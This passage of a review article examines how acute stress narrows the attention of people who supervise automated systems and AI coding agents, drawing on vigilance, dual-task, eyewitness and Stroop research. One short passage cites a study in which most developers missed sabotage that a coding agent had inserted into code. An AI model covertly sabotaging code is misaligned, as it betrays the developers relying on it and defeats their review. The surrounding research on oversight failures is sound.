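# Acute stress and the narrowing of attention in people who supervise automated systems and AI

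## What supervising a machine demands, and what acute stress is

Supervisory control is work in which a machine acts while a person monitors it, judges its outputs and intervenes when needed. Pilots do it while the autopilot flies, operators do it in the control rooms of power stations, and a growing number of people now do it with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little instruction. Much of the supervisor's job is looking in the right place at the right time. Acute stress, a response that lasts from minutes to about an hour, may interfere with this, because people under stress often seem to focus on one source of information and neglect others that still matter. Psychologists call this attentional narrowing. Whether it affects supervisors depends on what their work demands and on what counts as stress.

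### One developer, three agents

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software developer who runs three coding agents at once. One builds a user interface feature, another fixes a bug on the server, and the third writes tests. The agent fixing the bug stops to ask a question while the others carry on. Then the interface agent finishes, and the developer has to review its work and send it a new request. This set-up is ordinary, as eight of the 14 experienced developers interviewed for the paper usually worked with three sessions.

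The developer has to spread attention over all three agents, notice the rare moment when one goes wrong, and take over when it does. The interviews show people struggling with each of these. One developer relied on sideways glances and sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in a single session. The signals developers missed most consistently were errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. Taking over is a separate difficulty. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that showed the state of every agent and tried it with 16 developers, who completed their assigned tasks at a 63% higher rate but did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that needed it.

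The interviews behind these accounts did not measure stress, and the developer absorbed in one session may have been calm. People who watch machines also miss things when they aren't stressed, for two well-documented reasons.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they monitor for them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the laboratory in 1948. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or abolished the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, acknowledge that the cause is still unsettled. Observers may get worse at telling signals from background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or stop looking.

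Complacency is checking a reliable machine too little, and it can affect someone who is rested and alert. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Minimal review of the code accounted for 67% of the failures, and trust built up through routine use accounted for another 11%.

### Stress as a judgement about coping

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of stress. *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004), a review for NASA, groups the definitions into three types. The first defines stress as a cause, such as heat, noise or time pressure, but this ignores that the same noise can upset one person and leave another indifferent. The second defines it as a pattern of responses, mainly bodily ones, but bodily measures do not necessarily match what a person feels. The third defines it as a relation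 between person and situation, in which people are under stress when the demands they perceive exceed the resources they think they have.

The best-known version of this relational view is the appraisal model, which the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman set out in 1984. An appraisal is a person's judgement of what is at stake and whether they can cope. Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015) adopted the model in *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a NASA review of how pilots perform in emergencies. In their account, a person who meets a difficult situation first turns towards it. The heart beats faster, breathing quickens, and attention gathers on the problem. Dismukes and colleagues do not call this stress, because the person is still mobilising for a challenge and performance may well improve. Stress begins if the situation threatens the person, physically or socially,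 and the person doubts they can manage it. Anxiety then takes up some of the attention and working memory (the small store of information that a person can hold in mind and use at once) that the situation requires.

Suppose a coding agent reports that it has deleted a table from a live database. This is a challenge for a developer who knows that a recent backup exists and has restored one before, but a threat for a developer who is unsure whether anyone made a backup. The first few seconds may feel much the same to both.

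Staal prefers the psychologist Joseph McGrath's 1976 definition of stress as an interaction between how people perceive a demand, their ability to cope with it, and the importance of coping. Failing to finish a hard crossword, for example, causes few people stress because finishing it matters little to them.

Stress depends on perception, so a danger that nobody notices causes none. In *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, Yates, Klatzky and Young give the example of a surgical attendant who does not notice that a heart monitor is malfunctioning and so feels no stress, even though the patient is at risk. Likewise, people who supervise machines will make some of their worst oversights while completely calm, so a missed fault is not in itself a sign of stress. Stress can affect what supervisors do only once they perceive or expect trouble.

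### Arousal, workload, fatigue and chronic stress

Arousal is the general activation of body and mind, ranging from sleep to full alertness. It can rise without any sense of threat. For example, an operator who has just run up the stairs to the control room has a pounding heart but doesn't feel threatened. Staal notes that writers have often used "arousal" and "stress" as synonyms, which is one source of confusion about the inverted-U curve, the old idea that performance peaks at a moderate level of arousal.

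Workload also differs from both stress and task load. Task load is the demand that the task itself imposes, and an outsider can count it. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce between 34 and 47 tokens per second (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), while adults read about five tokens per second. Workload is the demand as the person experiences it, so it also depends on their skill and strategy. Someone who reads every line has a very different workload from someone who supervises the same agents but asks each for a short summary. The international standard on the subject makes a similar distinction but uses unhelpful names. Ernst, Scherpf and colleagues (2023) explain in *Assessment of the human response to acute mental stress* that the standard uses "mental stress" for the influences acting on a person and "mental strain" for their effect.

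A field exercise with robots shows how far stress, workload and fatigue can come apart in one supervisor. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, followed two trained commanders who took turns directing a swarm of drones and ground vehicles through a virtual-reality headset at a US Army training site. About every ten minutes the commander rated workload, stress and fatigue separately. On 16 November 2021 distinguished visitors watched the first 35 minutes of a two-hour shift, and the plan was to launch all 91 physical vehicles at once. The commander's stress stood at the maximum about a quarter of an hour before anything had moved. Selected ratings from the shift, rescaled to run up to 100, look like this:

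| Time | Workload | Stress | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 31.6 | 83.5 | 18 |
| 10:20 | 44.7 | 83.5 | 34 |
| 10:43 | 39.0 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 11:11 | 51.2 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 11:40 | 51.3 | 34 | 67 |
| 11:55 | 53.0 | 67 | 67 |

Stress was highest when the commander reported the least workload. It dropped after the visitors left, even though the commander's perceived workload kept rising. Fatigue rose almost throughout. These data come from one person on one morning, and the late jump in stress has no obvious explanation, but a single question at the end of the shift about how hard it had been would not have revealed these changes.

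Dismukes and colleagues exclude fatigue and lack of sleep from the causes of stress because fatigue tends to lower arousal and stress tends to raise it. They also point out that when demands exceed what a person can do, the person may deliberately concentrate on the important parts of the job and set the rest aside, or may become anxious and lose track of the rest. In both cases an observer sees someone attending to fewer sources, but only the anxious person is under stress, and the remedies may differ.

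In the standard that Ernst and colleagues follow, acute stress passes within hours and its effects fade with rest, while chronic stress lasts for months or years and can leave effects after its cause has gone. Yates and colleagues give long submarine tours as an example of chronic stress, and a year of night shifts in an understaffed control room would be another. In real work, the two are not always separate. The robot commanders, for example, were two weeks into an exercise in which the team averaged 13.5 hours a day on site, seven days a week.

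### The timing of noradrenaline and cortisol

The body responds to a perceived threat through a fast route and a slow one. The fast route goes through the nerves and releases noradrenaline, which acts both as a hormone in the blood and as a chemical messenger in the brain. Weckesser, Grosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects*, write that noradrenaline peaks within minutes of the onset of stress and returns to its earlier level within 15 minutes. In the slow route, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, prompts the pituitary gland to release a hormone into the blood. That hormone prompts the adrenal glands above the kidneys to make cortisol, which frees up stored energy.

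Cortisol begins to enter the bloodstream after about 15 minutes, according to Weckesser and colleagues. Ernst and colleagues report that it typically peaks between 5 and 30 minutes after the stressful event begins, and sometimes later. A peak at 5 minutes is hard to reconcile with a 15-minute delay, so the figures are best taken as approximate.

A supervisor who clears a fault in five minutes has probably finished before cortisol rises much, while one who struggles with it for forty minutes will have worked under the influence of both hormones. Experiments that test people half an hour after a stressful event therefore provide little evidence about the first moments of a takeover.

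### How laboratories produce stress

Weckesser and colleagues used the Maastricht Acute Stress Test, which takes 12 to 15 minutes. Participants alternately hold a hand in water at 2 to 5°C and count aloud backwards from 2043 in steps of 17, while a screen shows them their own face. In the control version, the water is lukewarm, participants count from 25 in steps of one, and the camera is off. Each of the 303 young men did both versions, a week apart, and so served as his own control.

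Another common method is public speaking. In the Trier Social Stress Test, participants give a speech to an audience of experimenters and then do mental arithmetic, and the audience responds negatively. Ernst and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) which found that such tests raise cortisol strongly when they involve other people's judgement, novelty, lack of control, and a performance the participant has reason to care about.

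Threat of shock induces anxiety through anticipation. In *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, Robinson, Vytal and colleagues (2013) reviewed experiments in which volunteers face an unpredictable electric shock. *The impact of induced anxiety on affective response inhibition* describes the usual comparison, between the same person's performance when a shock may come and when they know none will.

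According to Dismukes and colleagues, loud noise is the most common method of inducing stress in the laboratory, and also among the least convincing. Noise can distract people directly, interfere with how they process information or merely irritate them, all without making them feel threatened. Several of the classic dual-task experiments on the narrowing of attention used it. Dismukes and colleagues consider social anxiety and the threat of electric shock the laboratory stressors most similar to physical danger, though much milder.

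To find out whether a procedure has caused stress, researchers can ask the participants or measure their bodies, but both methods have limits. Lay people have broad and vague ideas of what stress is. Cortisol varies with the time of day, which is why Weckesser and colleagues ran their stress test between two and four in the afternoon. Alpha-amylase, a salivary enzyme that researchers use as a stand-in for noradrenaline, also depends on the flow of saliva. Ernst and colleagues put 65 volunteers through a stress test and recorded 60 vital signs, of which 15 changed significantly. Heart rate also rises with exertion. In the robot exercise, software that estimated physical effort from heart rate, breathing and posture classified the commander as physically overloaded at 10:00, although the commander was not active enough for that. Adams and colleagues attribute the error to stress.

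A check can also succeed while the effect remains small. Weckesser and colleagues confirmed that their test changed mood and the chemistry of saliva as intended. Yet it accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in good mood and 0.3% of the variation in cortisone, a by-product of cortisol. (Some of the men had also swallowed a dose of cortisol as part of the experiment, which added variation of its own.)

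Many laboratory studies never checked whether their procedure caused stress. Dismukes and colleagues found that researchers often assumed it did because earlier studies had accepted the procedure. This weakens the evidence both for and against narrowing. If people miss signals during loud noise and nobody has established that they felt threatened, the noise alone may be responsible. Nor does it count against narrowing when people miss nothing, because they may never have been under stress.

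Even where stress did occur, it was mild. Yates and colleagues describe an experiment in which students had six seconds to predict a number from the heights of two bars, and a wrong answer could do little more than embarrass them. Research ethics require experimenters to keep stress mild and to obtain informed consent, which largely removes surprise. Yet surprise is a large part of many stressful events outside the laboratory and of most machine failures.

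People who supervise AI from a desk seldom face physical danger. They risk losing data, money or the good opinion of colleagues, and sometimes other people's safety is at stake. The speech before a hostile audience may therefore be a better model of their stress than ice water, and perhaps than an in-flight emergency. This is a guess based on the kind of threat, since none of these procedures involves supervising an AI system.

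### The claim in four premises

The idea that stress draws a supervisor's attention towards its own cause, and away from everything else, breaks down into four premises:

1. Rising task load, flagging attention and unexpected outputs raise acute stress in supervisors.
2. Acute stress narrows attention.
3. Attention narrows towards the source of the stress.
4. Brief stress can help supervisory work, while intense or lasting stress harms it.

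Any of these premises could be false while the others hold. Having more outputs to check might make people busier without making them doubt that they can cope. Stress might scatter attention instead of concentrating it. The premise about what stress directs attention to matters most in practice, because a supervisor who focuses on the failing machine may be better placed to save it, while one who can think only of the visitors watching from the next room is not. Whether the job at that moment is to fix one thing or monitor many may affect how long stress can last, or how strong it can get, before it stops helping and starts to hinder.

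## What attentional narrowing is, and the experiments that established it

Attentional narrowing is the shift of attention towards one source or cue at the expense of others that still matter. The term covers at least three kinds of failure. To see how they differ, suppose one of a developer's three coding agents reports a serious error.

In spatial narrowing, a person attends to a smaller region of space. The developer stares at the error message and does not see an alert at the edge of the screen. In cue narrowing, the person uses fewer pieces of information within a single task. The developer can see everything, but judges the agent's repair only by whether the tests now pass and ignores the list of files it changed. In a failure to switch, the person stays on one task, perhaps doing it well, when another needs attention. The developer examines the repair thoroughly while a second agent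 waits twenty minutes for an answer.

Moving the alert to the middle of the screen might overcome spatial narrowing, but it wouldn't help a developer who sees the alert and carries on with the repair.

### Easterbrook's argument

Most later research starts from a review by the psychologist James Easterbrook. Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, wanted one principle that would explain why strong emotion improves performance on some occasions and spoils it on others. His argument concerns cue narrowing. It has four steps, as Pearson explains in *The Effect of Arousal on a Selective Attention Task* (1982):

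1. Anyone doing a task has many cues available, and only some of them are relevant to doing it well.
2. As arousal rises, the person uses fewer cues.
3. The irrelevant cues go first. The person is less distracted, so performance improves.
4. If arousal keeps rising, relevant cues go too, and performance falls.

Suppose an operator has to judge from temperature, pressure and sound whether a pump is failing while colleagues chat nearby. A little arousal helps the operator ignore the chatter, but a lot of it leaves the operator watching only the temperature and missing the other signs. This narrowing would explain the inverted-U curve, in which performance rises and then falls as arousal increases. Performance should also start to fall at lower arousal when nearly every cue matters, as is often true of supervising several machines at once, because there is little the operator can safely ignore.

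Easterbrook used the word "peripheral" for cues that are occasionally or partially relevant, wherever they are located. A light at the edge of someone's vision is not peripheral in this sense if it is the most useful cue. Many later experiments put the less important signals at the edge of vision, which made it hard to tell whether attention had narrowed to the more important cues or to the center of vision.

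The argument can also explain either result, since one can attribute better performance under arousal to the loss of irrelevant cues and worse performance to the loss of relevant ones. To test it, researchers need to decide in advance which cues matter more. Dual-task experiments do this by giving people a central task and a peripheral one and measuring performance on both.

### Lights at the edge of vision

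Bursill ran one of the first such experiments in 1958. Participants kept two moving pointers aligned while watching for flashes from six lights spread out towards the edge of their vision. Some had spent an hour in a room at 60–70°F (about 16–21°C) and others in one at 95–105°F (about 35–41°C). The hot group missed more lights, especially the ones farthest out. Bursill claimed that attention had narrowed spatially, describing a "funneling of the field of awareness". Pearson reports that tracking got slightly worse in the heat, whereas Spencer (1987), in *Effects of noise on visual orienting*, says it did not change.

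The psychologist Robert Hockey repeated the experiment in 1970 with noise in place of heat. The noise was 70 decibels in the quiet condition and 100 in the loud one, and the lights were 20, 50 and 80 degrees from the centre. Hockey told participants to prioritise the tracking task. Their tracking got worse over the session in the quiet condition, but not in loud noise. In loud noise they also detected slightly more of the central lights and fewer of those farther out.

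Hockey saw two possible reasons why the central lights had benefited. They were close to the tracking task, so people who looked at the task more would also see more of those lights. Or people may have come to expect flashes near the centre, because anyone who misses some of the outer flashes will conclude that most flashes occur there and will watch the centre more closely.

A second experiment separated these explanations. Each light stayed on until the participant responded, so nobody could miss the outer lights and underestimate how often they came on. In one version, all the lights were equally likely to come on, and noise did not speed up responses to the central ones. In the other, the odds favoured the central lights by four to one, and noise shortened reaction times to the lights at 20 degrees and lengthened them at 50 and 80 degrees. The effect of noise therefore depended on how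 likely a light was to come on, not on where it was.

Noise had therefore made people attend even more to whatever they were already attending to most, rather than shrinking their visual field. Hockey, in *Individual differences in performance changes due to loud noise*, called this effect an "amplification of all strengths of attentional priorities".

Cornsweet's 1969 experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants pressed a button to show which of two lights in front of them had come on. On half the trials, another light, at 90 degrees to their line of sight, came on half a second earlier and indicated the answer. Participants under threat of electric shock responded faster when they had this clue, but the others did not respond significantly faster. If threat had narrowed the field of vision, the threatened participants should have been the ones who missed the clue. *Cognitive tunneling*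 (1983) put the main task at the edge of vision instead of the usual center. High-school volunteers did the task alone or in front of an audience that was judging them, and the results partly supported the prediction that they would do it equally well under stress.

For people who supervise AI from a desk, neglecting low-priority information can be a much bigger problem than visual narrowing. A developer whose three agents run in three tabs of one window can see only one of them at a time, so a narrower visual field would make little difference.

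Hockey's result has a mixed record. In 1978 Forster and Grierson tried to reproduce it in Hockey's laboratory, using his equipment, and found no significant difference between noise and quiet. They tested only eight people, and Hartley later calculated that they would have needed 32 for an 85% chance of reproducing the effect. Their loud noise was also quieter than Hockey's, at 92 decibels, although other researchers have produced arousal with less. More seriously, someone had altered the equipment since Hockey used it. Forster and Grierson's participants kept on target only 30–40% of the time, compared with 60–70% in the original experiment. Hockey suggested that they had become discouraged and stopped giving priority to the tracking task.

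An experiment with ice water makes this suggestion more plausible. In *Interaction of Arousal and Task Difficulty upon Perceptual Restriction*, participants did a central task while estimating how many dots, from one to eight, surrounded it. Half of them had a hand in ice water. This group estimated the dots less well than the others when the central task was fairly easy, but better when it was extremely difficult. The paper interprets this to mean that the range of cues people use depends on the difficulty of the material as well as on arousal. Another possibility is that people in discomfort gave up on the central task when they couldn't do it and turned to the dots.

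Hartley's own attempt in 1981 used 95-decibel noise and a tracking task about as hard as the original. Noise again slowed responses to the outer lights and sped up responses to the central ones, but it made tracking worse instead of better.

Pearson dropped the tracking task. Eighteen students, and then 24 more in an hour-long version, pressed a bar whenever a dot appeared on a screen. In some blocks, 120 of the 144 dots appeared in the centre, and in others most appeared around it. The students responded faster where they expected a dot, but loud noise did not increase that advantage. This is evidence against Hockey's account, but it isn't decisive, because the students had no second task to neglect and even the outermost dots were only about 13 degrees from the centre, closer than any of Hockey's lights.

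Pearson also wrote that nobody had found noise to sharpen attention to signals that people expected at the edge of vision. But Spencer credits Hockey, who supervised Spencer's doctorate, with finding something close to this in 1969, when noise improved the detection of outer lights that participants had reason to treat as important.

Spencer cites a 1982 analysis by the psychologist Michael Eysenck in which well over half of the relevant dual-task studies fitted the idea that arousal makes attention more selective. That is a tendency rather than a law, and the analysis covered only published studies, where null results are probably underrepresented. Spencer also notes that noise can raise adrenaline, but this is evidence only of arousal, not of stress.

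### Divers and the threat of shock

Weltman, Smith and Egstrom came closer to testing stress itself. In 1971 they took novice divers through frightening simulated dives in a pressure chamber. The divers performed a central task while also trying to detect lights at the edge of vision. Dismukes and colleagues report that the divers' heart rates rose and that their own ratings confirmed their anxiety. Many other experiments lack this check that participants were actually stressed. Under stress the divers detected fewer of the outer lights, but their performance on the central task did not change.

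The experiment shows a selective loss but not which kind of narrowing caused it. The divers' visual field may have contracted, or they may have given the lights a lower priority. Dismukes and colleagues suggest that stress may have disrupted people's control over moving attention between tasks. The central task required more continuous attention than the lights, so a diver who had trouble switching would have stayed with it by default. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to put the important task at the edge of vision, or measure how long people take to switch tasks.

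In 1974, Bacon threatened participants with electric shock while they tracked a moving target. Dismukes and colleagues report that the threat impaired the tracking, apparently because participants used fewer of the available cues, whereas Spencer reports that it impaired a secondary task of detecting sounds. If Spencer is right, spatial narrowing cannot explain the impairment, because the missed signals were not visual. Staal adds that Bacon thought participants had processed the peripheral cues less, but left open whether they had attended more closely to the central ones.

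Twenty years earlier, Kohn had also used the threat of shock, in experiments where people interpreted comic strips and recalled a story. Under threat they remembered fewer details and tended to remember the main features. This looks like cue narrowing, because the story was a single task with no other to switch to. But Kohn tested recall, and people can fail to recall a detail they noticed at the time.

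In 1972 Alan Baddeley published the best-known account of how attention narrows in real danger. He reviewed studies of people who faced physical risk, including divers who were worse at moving bolts from one set of holes to another in the open sea than on land. He concluded that "danger affects performance" by changing the breadth of a person's attention, and that rising arousal concentrates attention on whatever the person considers most important.

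Baddeley also thought that experience protects people by inhibiting their anxiety. A 1968 experiment by Hammerton and Tickner fits this idea. They gave army parachutists with three levels of experience a tracking task well before a jump, just before it and afterwards. Only the less experienced men got worse at the task just before the jump.

None of these tasks measured what people were attending to. A diver who was slow with the bolts may have overlooked something, but may also have been watching for danger, had cold hands or struggled to keep steady in the water. Dismukes and colleagues think some disruption of attention probably played a part, but they accept that the studies don't show it was narrowing. Baddeley's account plausibly extends the findings of the dual-task experiments to real danger, but it doesn't independently prove that they apply there.

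### Weapon focus

Witnesses to a crime tend to look at the weapon and remember less about everything else, including the face of the person holding it. Loftus, Loftus and Messo demonstrated this "weapon focus" in 1987, and it seems to be a clear everyday case of stress narrowing attention. It resembles a supervisor's fixation on a failing machine because in both cases the source of the danger attracts attention.

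But a gun might attract attention from someone who feels no stress. Dismukes and colleagues point out that people tend to look at objects with emotional significance, and that this alone may explain the laboratory results, although real victims very probably are under stress. Staal describes experiments by Öhman, Flykt and Esteves in which people searched grids of pictures for the odd one out. They found a snake or spider among flowers or mushrooms faster than the reverse, without any procedure to put them under stress. New or striking things also draw attention automatically, so an unfamiliar red banner on a dashboard could hold a supervisor's gaze even without stress.

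An experiment can separate the effect of stress from the attraction of an object by showing everyone the same object and putting only some of them under stress. Esch, Kortenhoeven and colleagues (2026), in *The impacts of acute stress on visual attention and memory*, used security-camera footage of an armed robbery in a shop. Before watching it, 28 people went through the Maastricht test, a stress procedure that uses ice water and mental arithmetic, and 30 others did not. Eye-tracking showed that the stressed group spent significantly more time looking at the robber, the gun and the cash register. They also looked back at the shop employee's face more often.

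Stress therefore changed where people looked, even though both groups saw the same gun. The stress came from the laboratory procedure, yet the extra attention went to the important parts of the film, including the cash register, which is central to a robbery but not threatening. This fits Hockey's amplified priorities better than the idea that a threatening object monopolises attention.

It is less certain whether the extra looking at these items impaired the viewers' memory. The stressed group did slightly worse on a later memory test, but the p-value was 0.07, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if stress had no effect. In an earlier eyewitness experiment, *Easterbrook's hypothesis and eyewitness cue utilization*, Hill (1983) found no significant interaction between arousal and witnesses' errors, and concluded that the phenomenon may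 be less robust than people had supposed.

### Telling narrowing from other reasons for missing things

Attention narrows only when it shifts toward one thing and away from something else that still matters. A missed signal is therefore not enough to show narrowing. One also needs to know what the person attended to before, or what a similar person attends to without stress.

In 1978 Hockey adopted a looser standard, counting attention as more selective if performance improved on the main task but not on the secondary one, or if it held steady on the main task and fell on the secondary one. The clearest evidence of a shift in attention is a gain on one task and a loss on the other, as in his 1970 experiment. If performance improves on the main task without falling on the secondary one, people may simply be trying harder. If it falls only on the secondary task, as with Weltman's divers, they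 may have less attention overall and be using what remains to protect the main task.

It can be hard to tell whether deliberate prioritising counts as narrowing. A developer who pauses two agents to deal with a third has not narrowed attention in the sense that matters here, because a paused agent does nothing that needs watching. If the developer ignores the two agents while they are still running, attention has narrowed, even if the decision was calm and sensible, so narrowing can occur without stress. Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin showed this in 1952 by paying some participants bonuses for high scores. The bonuses improved performance on a central tracking task and worsened it on peripheral tasks, as a stressor might.

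Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but plainly visible while attending to something else. In a well-known demonstration, viewers count the passes in a film of a basketball game, and many never notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. The instruction to count is enough to concentrate their attention, without any stress. To attribute a supervisor's failure to notice something odd to stress, researchers would have to show that supervisors under stress miss such things more often than calm supervisors doing the same work.

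Boredom is easier to rule out as the cause of a missed signal, because a bored person pays less attention to the whole job and no part of it gets more. Arousal may even help. Davies and Hockey found in 1966 that 95-decibel noise improved performance towards the end of a 32-minute visual checking task. Hockey's explanation is that people get bored with simple, slow tasks, and noise directs more of their attention to the task. Tiredness can produce the opposite of narrowing. After a night without sleep, Hockey's participants prioritised the parts of their task more evenly. They got worse at tracking and at detecting the frequent central lights, but no worse at detecting the rare outer ones.

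### Six displays

In 1973, Hockey published the experiment most like supervisory work. Participants monitored three displays for faults and had to press a display's button to see its state briefly, so their button presses recorded how they divided their attention. They already favoured the display most likely to show a fault, and noise strengthened this preference. As the session went on, noise also made them less inclined to look again before reporting a fault.

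An example with invented numbers shows how such a shift can lengthen the gaps between looks at the other displays. A supervisor has six displays, looks at one at a time for 5 seconds, and chooses the next at random. If all six get equal shares of looks, the supervisor sees each one about every 30 seconds on average (5 ÷ 1/6). If 70% of looks go to one display and 6% to each of the other five, the supervisor sees the favoured display about every 7 seconds (5 ÷ 0.70), but each of the others only about every 83 seconds (5 ÷ 0.06).

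Suppose also that a warning stays on a display for 30 seconds, long enough for six looks. The chance that the supervisor misses it is the chance that all six looks go elsewhere:

| | Equal shares | 70% on one display |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval, favoured display | 30 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Average interval, each other display | 30 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Chance of missing a warning, favoured display | 33% | under 0.1% |
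| Chance of missing a warning, each other display | 33% | 69% |

Whether this shift of attention helps the supervisor depends on where the warnings occur. If all six displays are equally likely to show one, the supervisor misses 58% of warnings after the shift, compared with 33% before it. But if 70% of warnings appear on the favoured display and 6% on each of the others, the proportion missed falls from 33% to 21%.

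Real supervisors remember which display they have neglected and go back to it, so the intervals between looks would be more regular than in this example, where looks are random. A complete failure to switch would be worse than anything in the table, because the supervisor would not look at the other five displays until the episode ended.

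## Why stress redirects attention, and whether it always narrows it

Hockey's experiments suggest that arousal makes people attend even more to whatever already has most of their attention, but they don't explain why, or establish what happens when the cause of the stress is unrelated to the task. Suppose one of the developer's three coding agents has just deleted a table from a live database. The stress comes from the work, and watching that agent closely may be the right thing to do. Now suppose all three agents are running normally, but the developer's manager is sitting nearby, watching. The developer might concentrate harder on the agents, or might be able to think only about the manager. Psychologists have theories that predict each outcome.

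### The rival explanations

The attentional selectivity view is the closest to Easterbrook's. On this view, coping with stress uses up part of a person's limited capacity for processing information, and the person compensates by focusing the rest on whatever matters to the task. Weckesser and colleagues describe this as a strategic shift and say noradrenaline may assist it by making nerve cells respond more selectively. If this view is right, the developer with an audience should become less distractible.

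The resource depletion view assumes the same loss of capacity but no compensation. The remaining capacity is enough only for things that are easy to notice, whether or not they matter. On this view, an operator would notice a flashing banner but miss an inconspicuous log line that explains the fault. Weckesser and colleagues quote a description of this state as "indiscriminate hypervigilance", in which people notice more possible threats but do worse at their task. According to ironic process theory, a related idea, stress also makes the things people are trying to ignore come to mind more readily.

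Michael Eysenck, who carried out the 1982 analysis of dual-task studies, also developed attentional control theory with his colleagues. The theory distinguishes attention guided by a person's goals from attention captured by sights and sounds. It holds that anxiety weakens goal-directed control, partly because worry occupies working memory, and so gives sights and sounds more influence. The theory also separates effectiveness, which is whether people get the right answer, from efficiency, which is how much time and effort the answer takes. Anxious people may remain accurate for a while but become slower and easier to distract.

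If worry impairs performance by occupying working memory, it should impair people with a larger working memory less. Dismukes and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Johnson and Gronlund that fits this prediction. Among people with an average or small working memory, those prone to anxiety did much worse than others at a demanding pair of tasks. Proneness to anxiety made much less difference among people with a large working memory.

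Hermans and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the effect of stress changes over time, as different networks of brain regions become dominant. Noradrenaline first favours the salience network, which picks out striking or urgent events, over the control network, which people need for planning and handling several tasks at once. As cortisol rises, the control network recovers. On this account, in the first few minutes the developer should be quick to notice an alarm but poor at managing three agents, and should manage them better an hour later.

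In 2011 the psychologists Mara Mather and Matthew Sutherland proposed the theory of arousal-biased competition. Sights, sounds and thoughts always compete for attention, and arousal strengthens whichever already has priority and weakens the others. Something may have priority because it serves the person's goals, stands out, or has emotional meaning. The theory is close to Hockey's amplified priorities, but it also covers priorities the person did not choose. It predicts that the developer will concentrate on whichever had priority before the arousal began, the agents or the manager. Like Easterbrook's argument, it can fit almost any result unless researchers establish in advance what has priority.

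These explanations mostly agree when the task itself causes the stress. A deleted table matters to the developer's goals, is hard to overlook and threatens the developer's reputation, so it should attract attention under any of the explanations. A supervisor's staring at a failing machine is therefore not evidence for one explanation over another. The explanations disagree about how well the supervisor will then deal with the failure.

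The theories disagree more sharply when the source of stress is unrelated to the task. Selectivity predicts less distraction, attentional control theory predicts more, and the network account predicts more at first and less later. Most laboratory stressors, such as ice water and hostile audiences, have nothing to do with the tasks they accompany, such as naming colours or classifying digits. Laboratory experiments are therefore better evidence about the developer with an audience than about the developer dealing with the deleted table.

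### Conflicting results on the Stroop test

The most common way to test these predictions is the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word while ignoring what the word says. If the word "red" appears in green ink, they have to suppress "red" to say "green". Researchers use the extra time this takes, called interference, to measure how much the irrelevant word affects people's responses.

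Chajut and Algom (2003), in *Selective attention improves under stress*, used the Stroop task to compare three accounts of how stress affects attention: selectivity, depletion and ironic process theory. *Association of Exercise with Inhibitory Control and Prefrontal Brain Activity* describes their participants as 160 first-year university students, whom they put under stress with harder tests, time pressure and threats to the ego. Irrelevant features of the words affected the students' performance under low stress, but under high stress the students focused better on the colour, as selectivity predicts.

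Keinan and colleagues had found the opposite in 1999. According to Dismukes and colleagues, social stress increased interference in the Keinan team's Stroop test and in several similar tests. The type of stressor does not obviously explain the difference, because Chajut and Algom's stress was also partly social.

The threat of electric shock has produced equally mixed results. Robinson and colleagues list one study in which it made no difference to interference, two in which it made performance worse and one in which it made performance better. Two of these studies came from the same research group but found opposite effects. Choi and colleagues asked people to say whether a picture showed a house or a building while ignoring a word printed across it. When the word contradicted the picture, the threat of shock made people do worse. Choi and colleagues suggested that watching for the shock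 had used mental resources that people needed to resolve the conflict. Hu and colleagues used a Stroop test in 2012 and found that the threat reduced interference.

Hu's participants also responded more slowly overall. Attentional control theory predicts this slowing, while selectivity predicts the reduced interference. A developer in the same state would take longer over every decision but be less easily misled by irrelevant details.

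Other studies found no effect. Ishizuka and colleagues had students do a spoken version of the test with a hand in cold water, and the students did not perform significantly better or worse than a control group. *Association of Exercise with Inhibitory Control and Prefrontal Brain Activity* found that social stress neither improved nor impaired performance in people aged 16 to 20.

An average can mislead even with a larger sample. *Hedonic Consumption in Times of Stress* tested about 440 people after either a pleasurable or a neutral consumption experience. Average interference was 0.04 under moderate stress and 0.06 without it, but the whole difference came from the people who had had the pleasurable experience. Their interference without stress was 0.08, while the neutral group's was 0.04 with or without stress. Stress seems only to have cancelled the effect of the pleasure.

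Even when interference really falls, people may not be selecting better. Duehnen, Vogel and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress*, point out that people under stress may answer on less evidence, which gives the irrelevant word less time to affect the response. Answering on less evidence should make people faster, so this cannot easily explain the results of Hu's participants, who slowed down.

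Depletion can also reduce distraction. During an easy task, people's spare attention goes automatically to irrelevant things nearby, which interfere less when a hard task leaves no attention to spare. *Acute Stress and Perceptual Load Consume the Same Attentional Resources* argues that stress draws on the same supply as a hard task. If so, stress could reduce distraction by using up spare attention, without improving focus. If the task then became harder, people with better focus would still do well, while those who had only run out of spare attention would start to fail at the task itself.

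Researchers also dispute what the Stroop test measures. *The loci of Stroop effects* explains that many now treat it as a test of cognitive control, which includes holding back responses and switching between tasks as well as selecting what to attend to. Two experiments could therefore produce opposite results because stress affected different parts of performance on the test.

A more basic limitation of the Stroop test for understanding AI supervision is that the word is always irrelevant, so ignoring it is always right. A supervisor watching three agents cannot ignore two of them, so a form of stress that improved Stroop scores might make that supervisor worse at the job.

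### When everything matters

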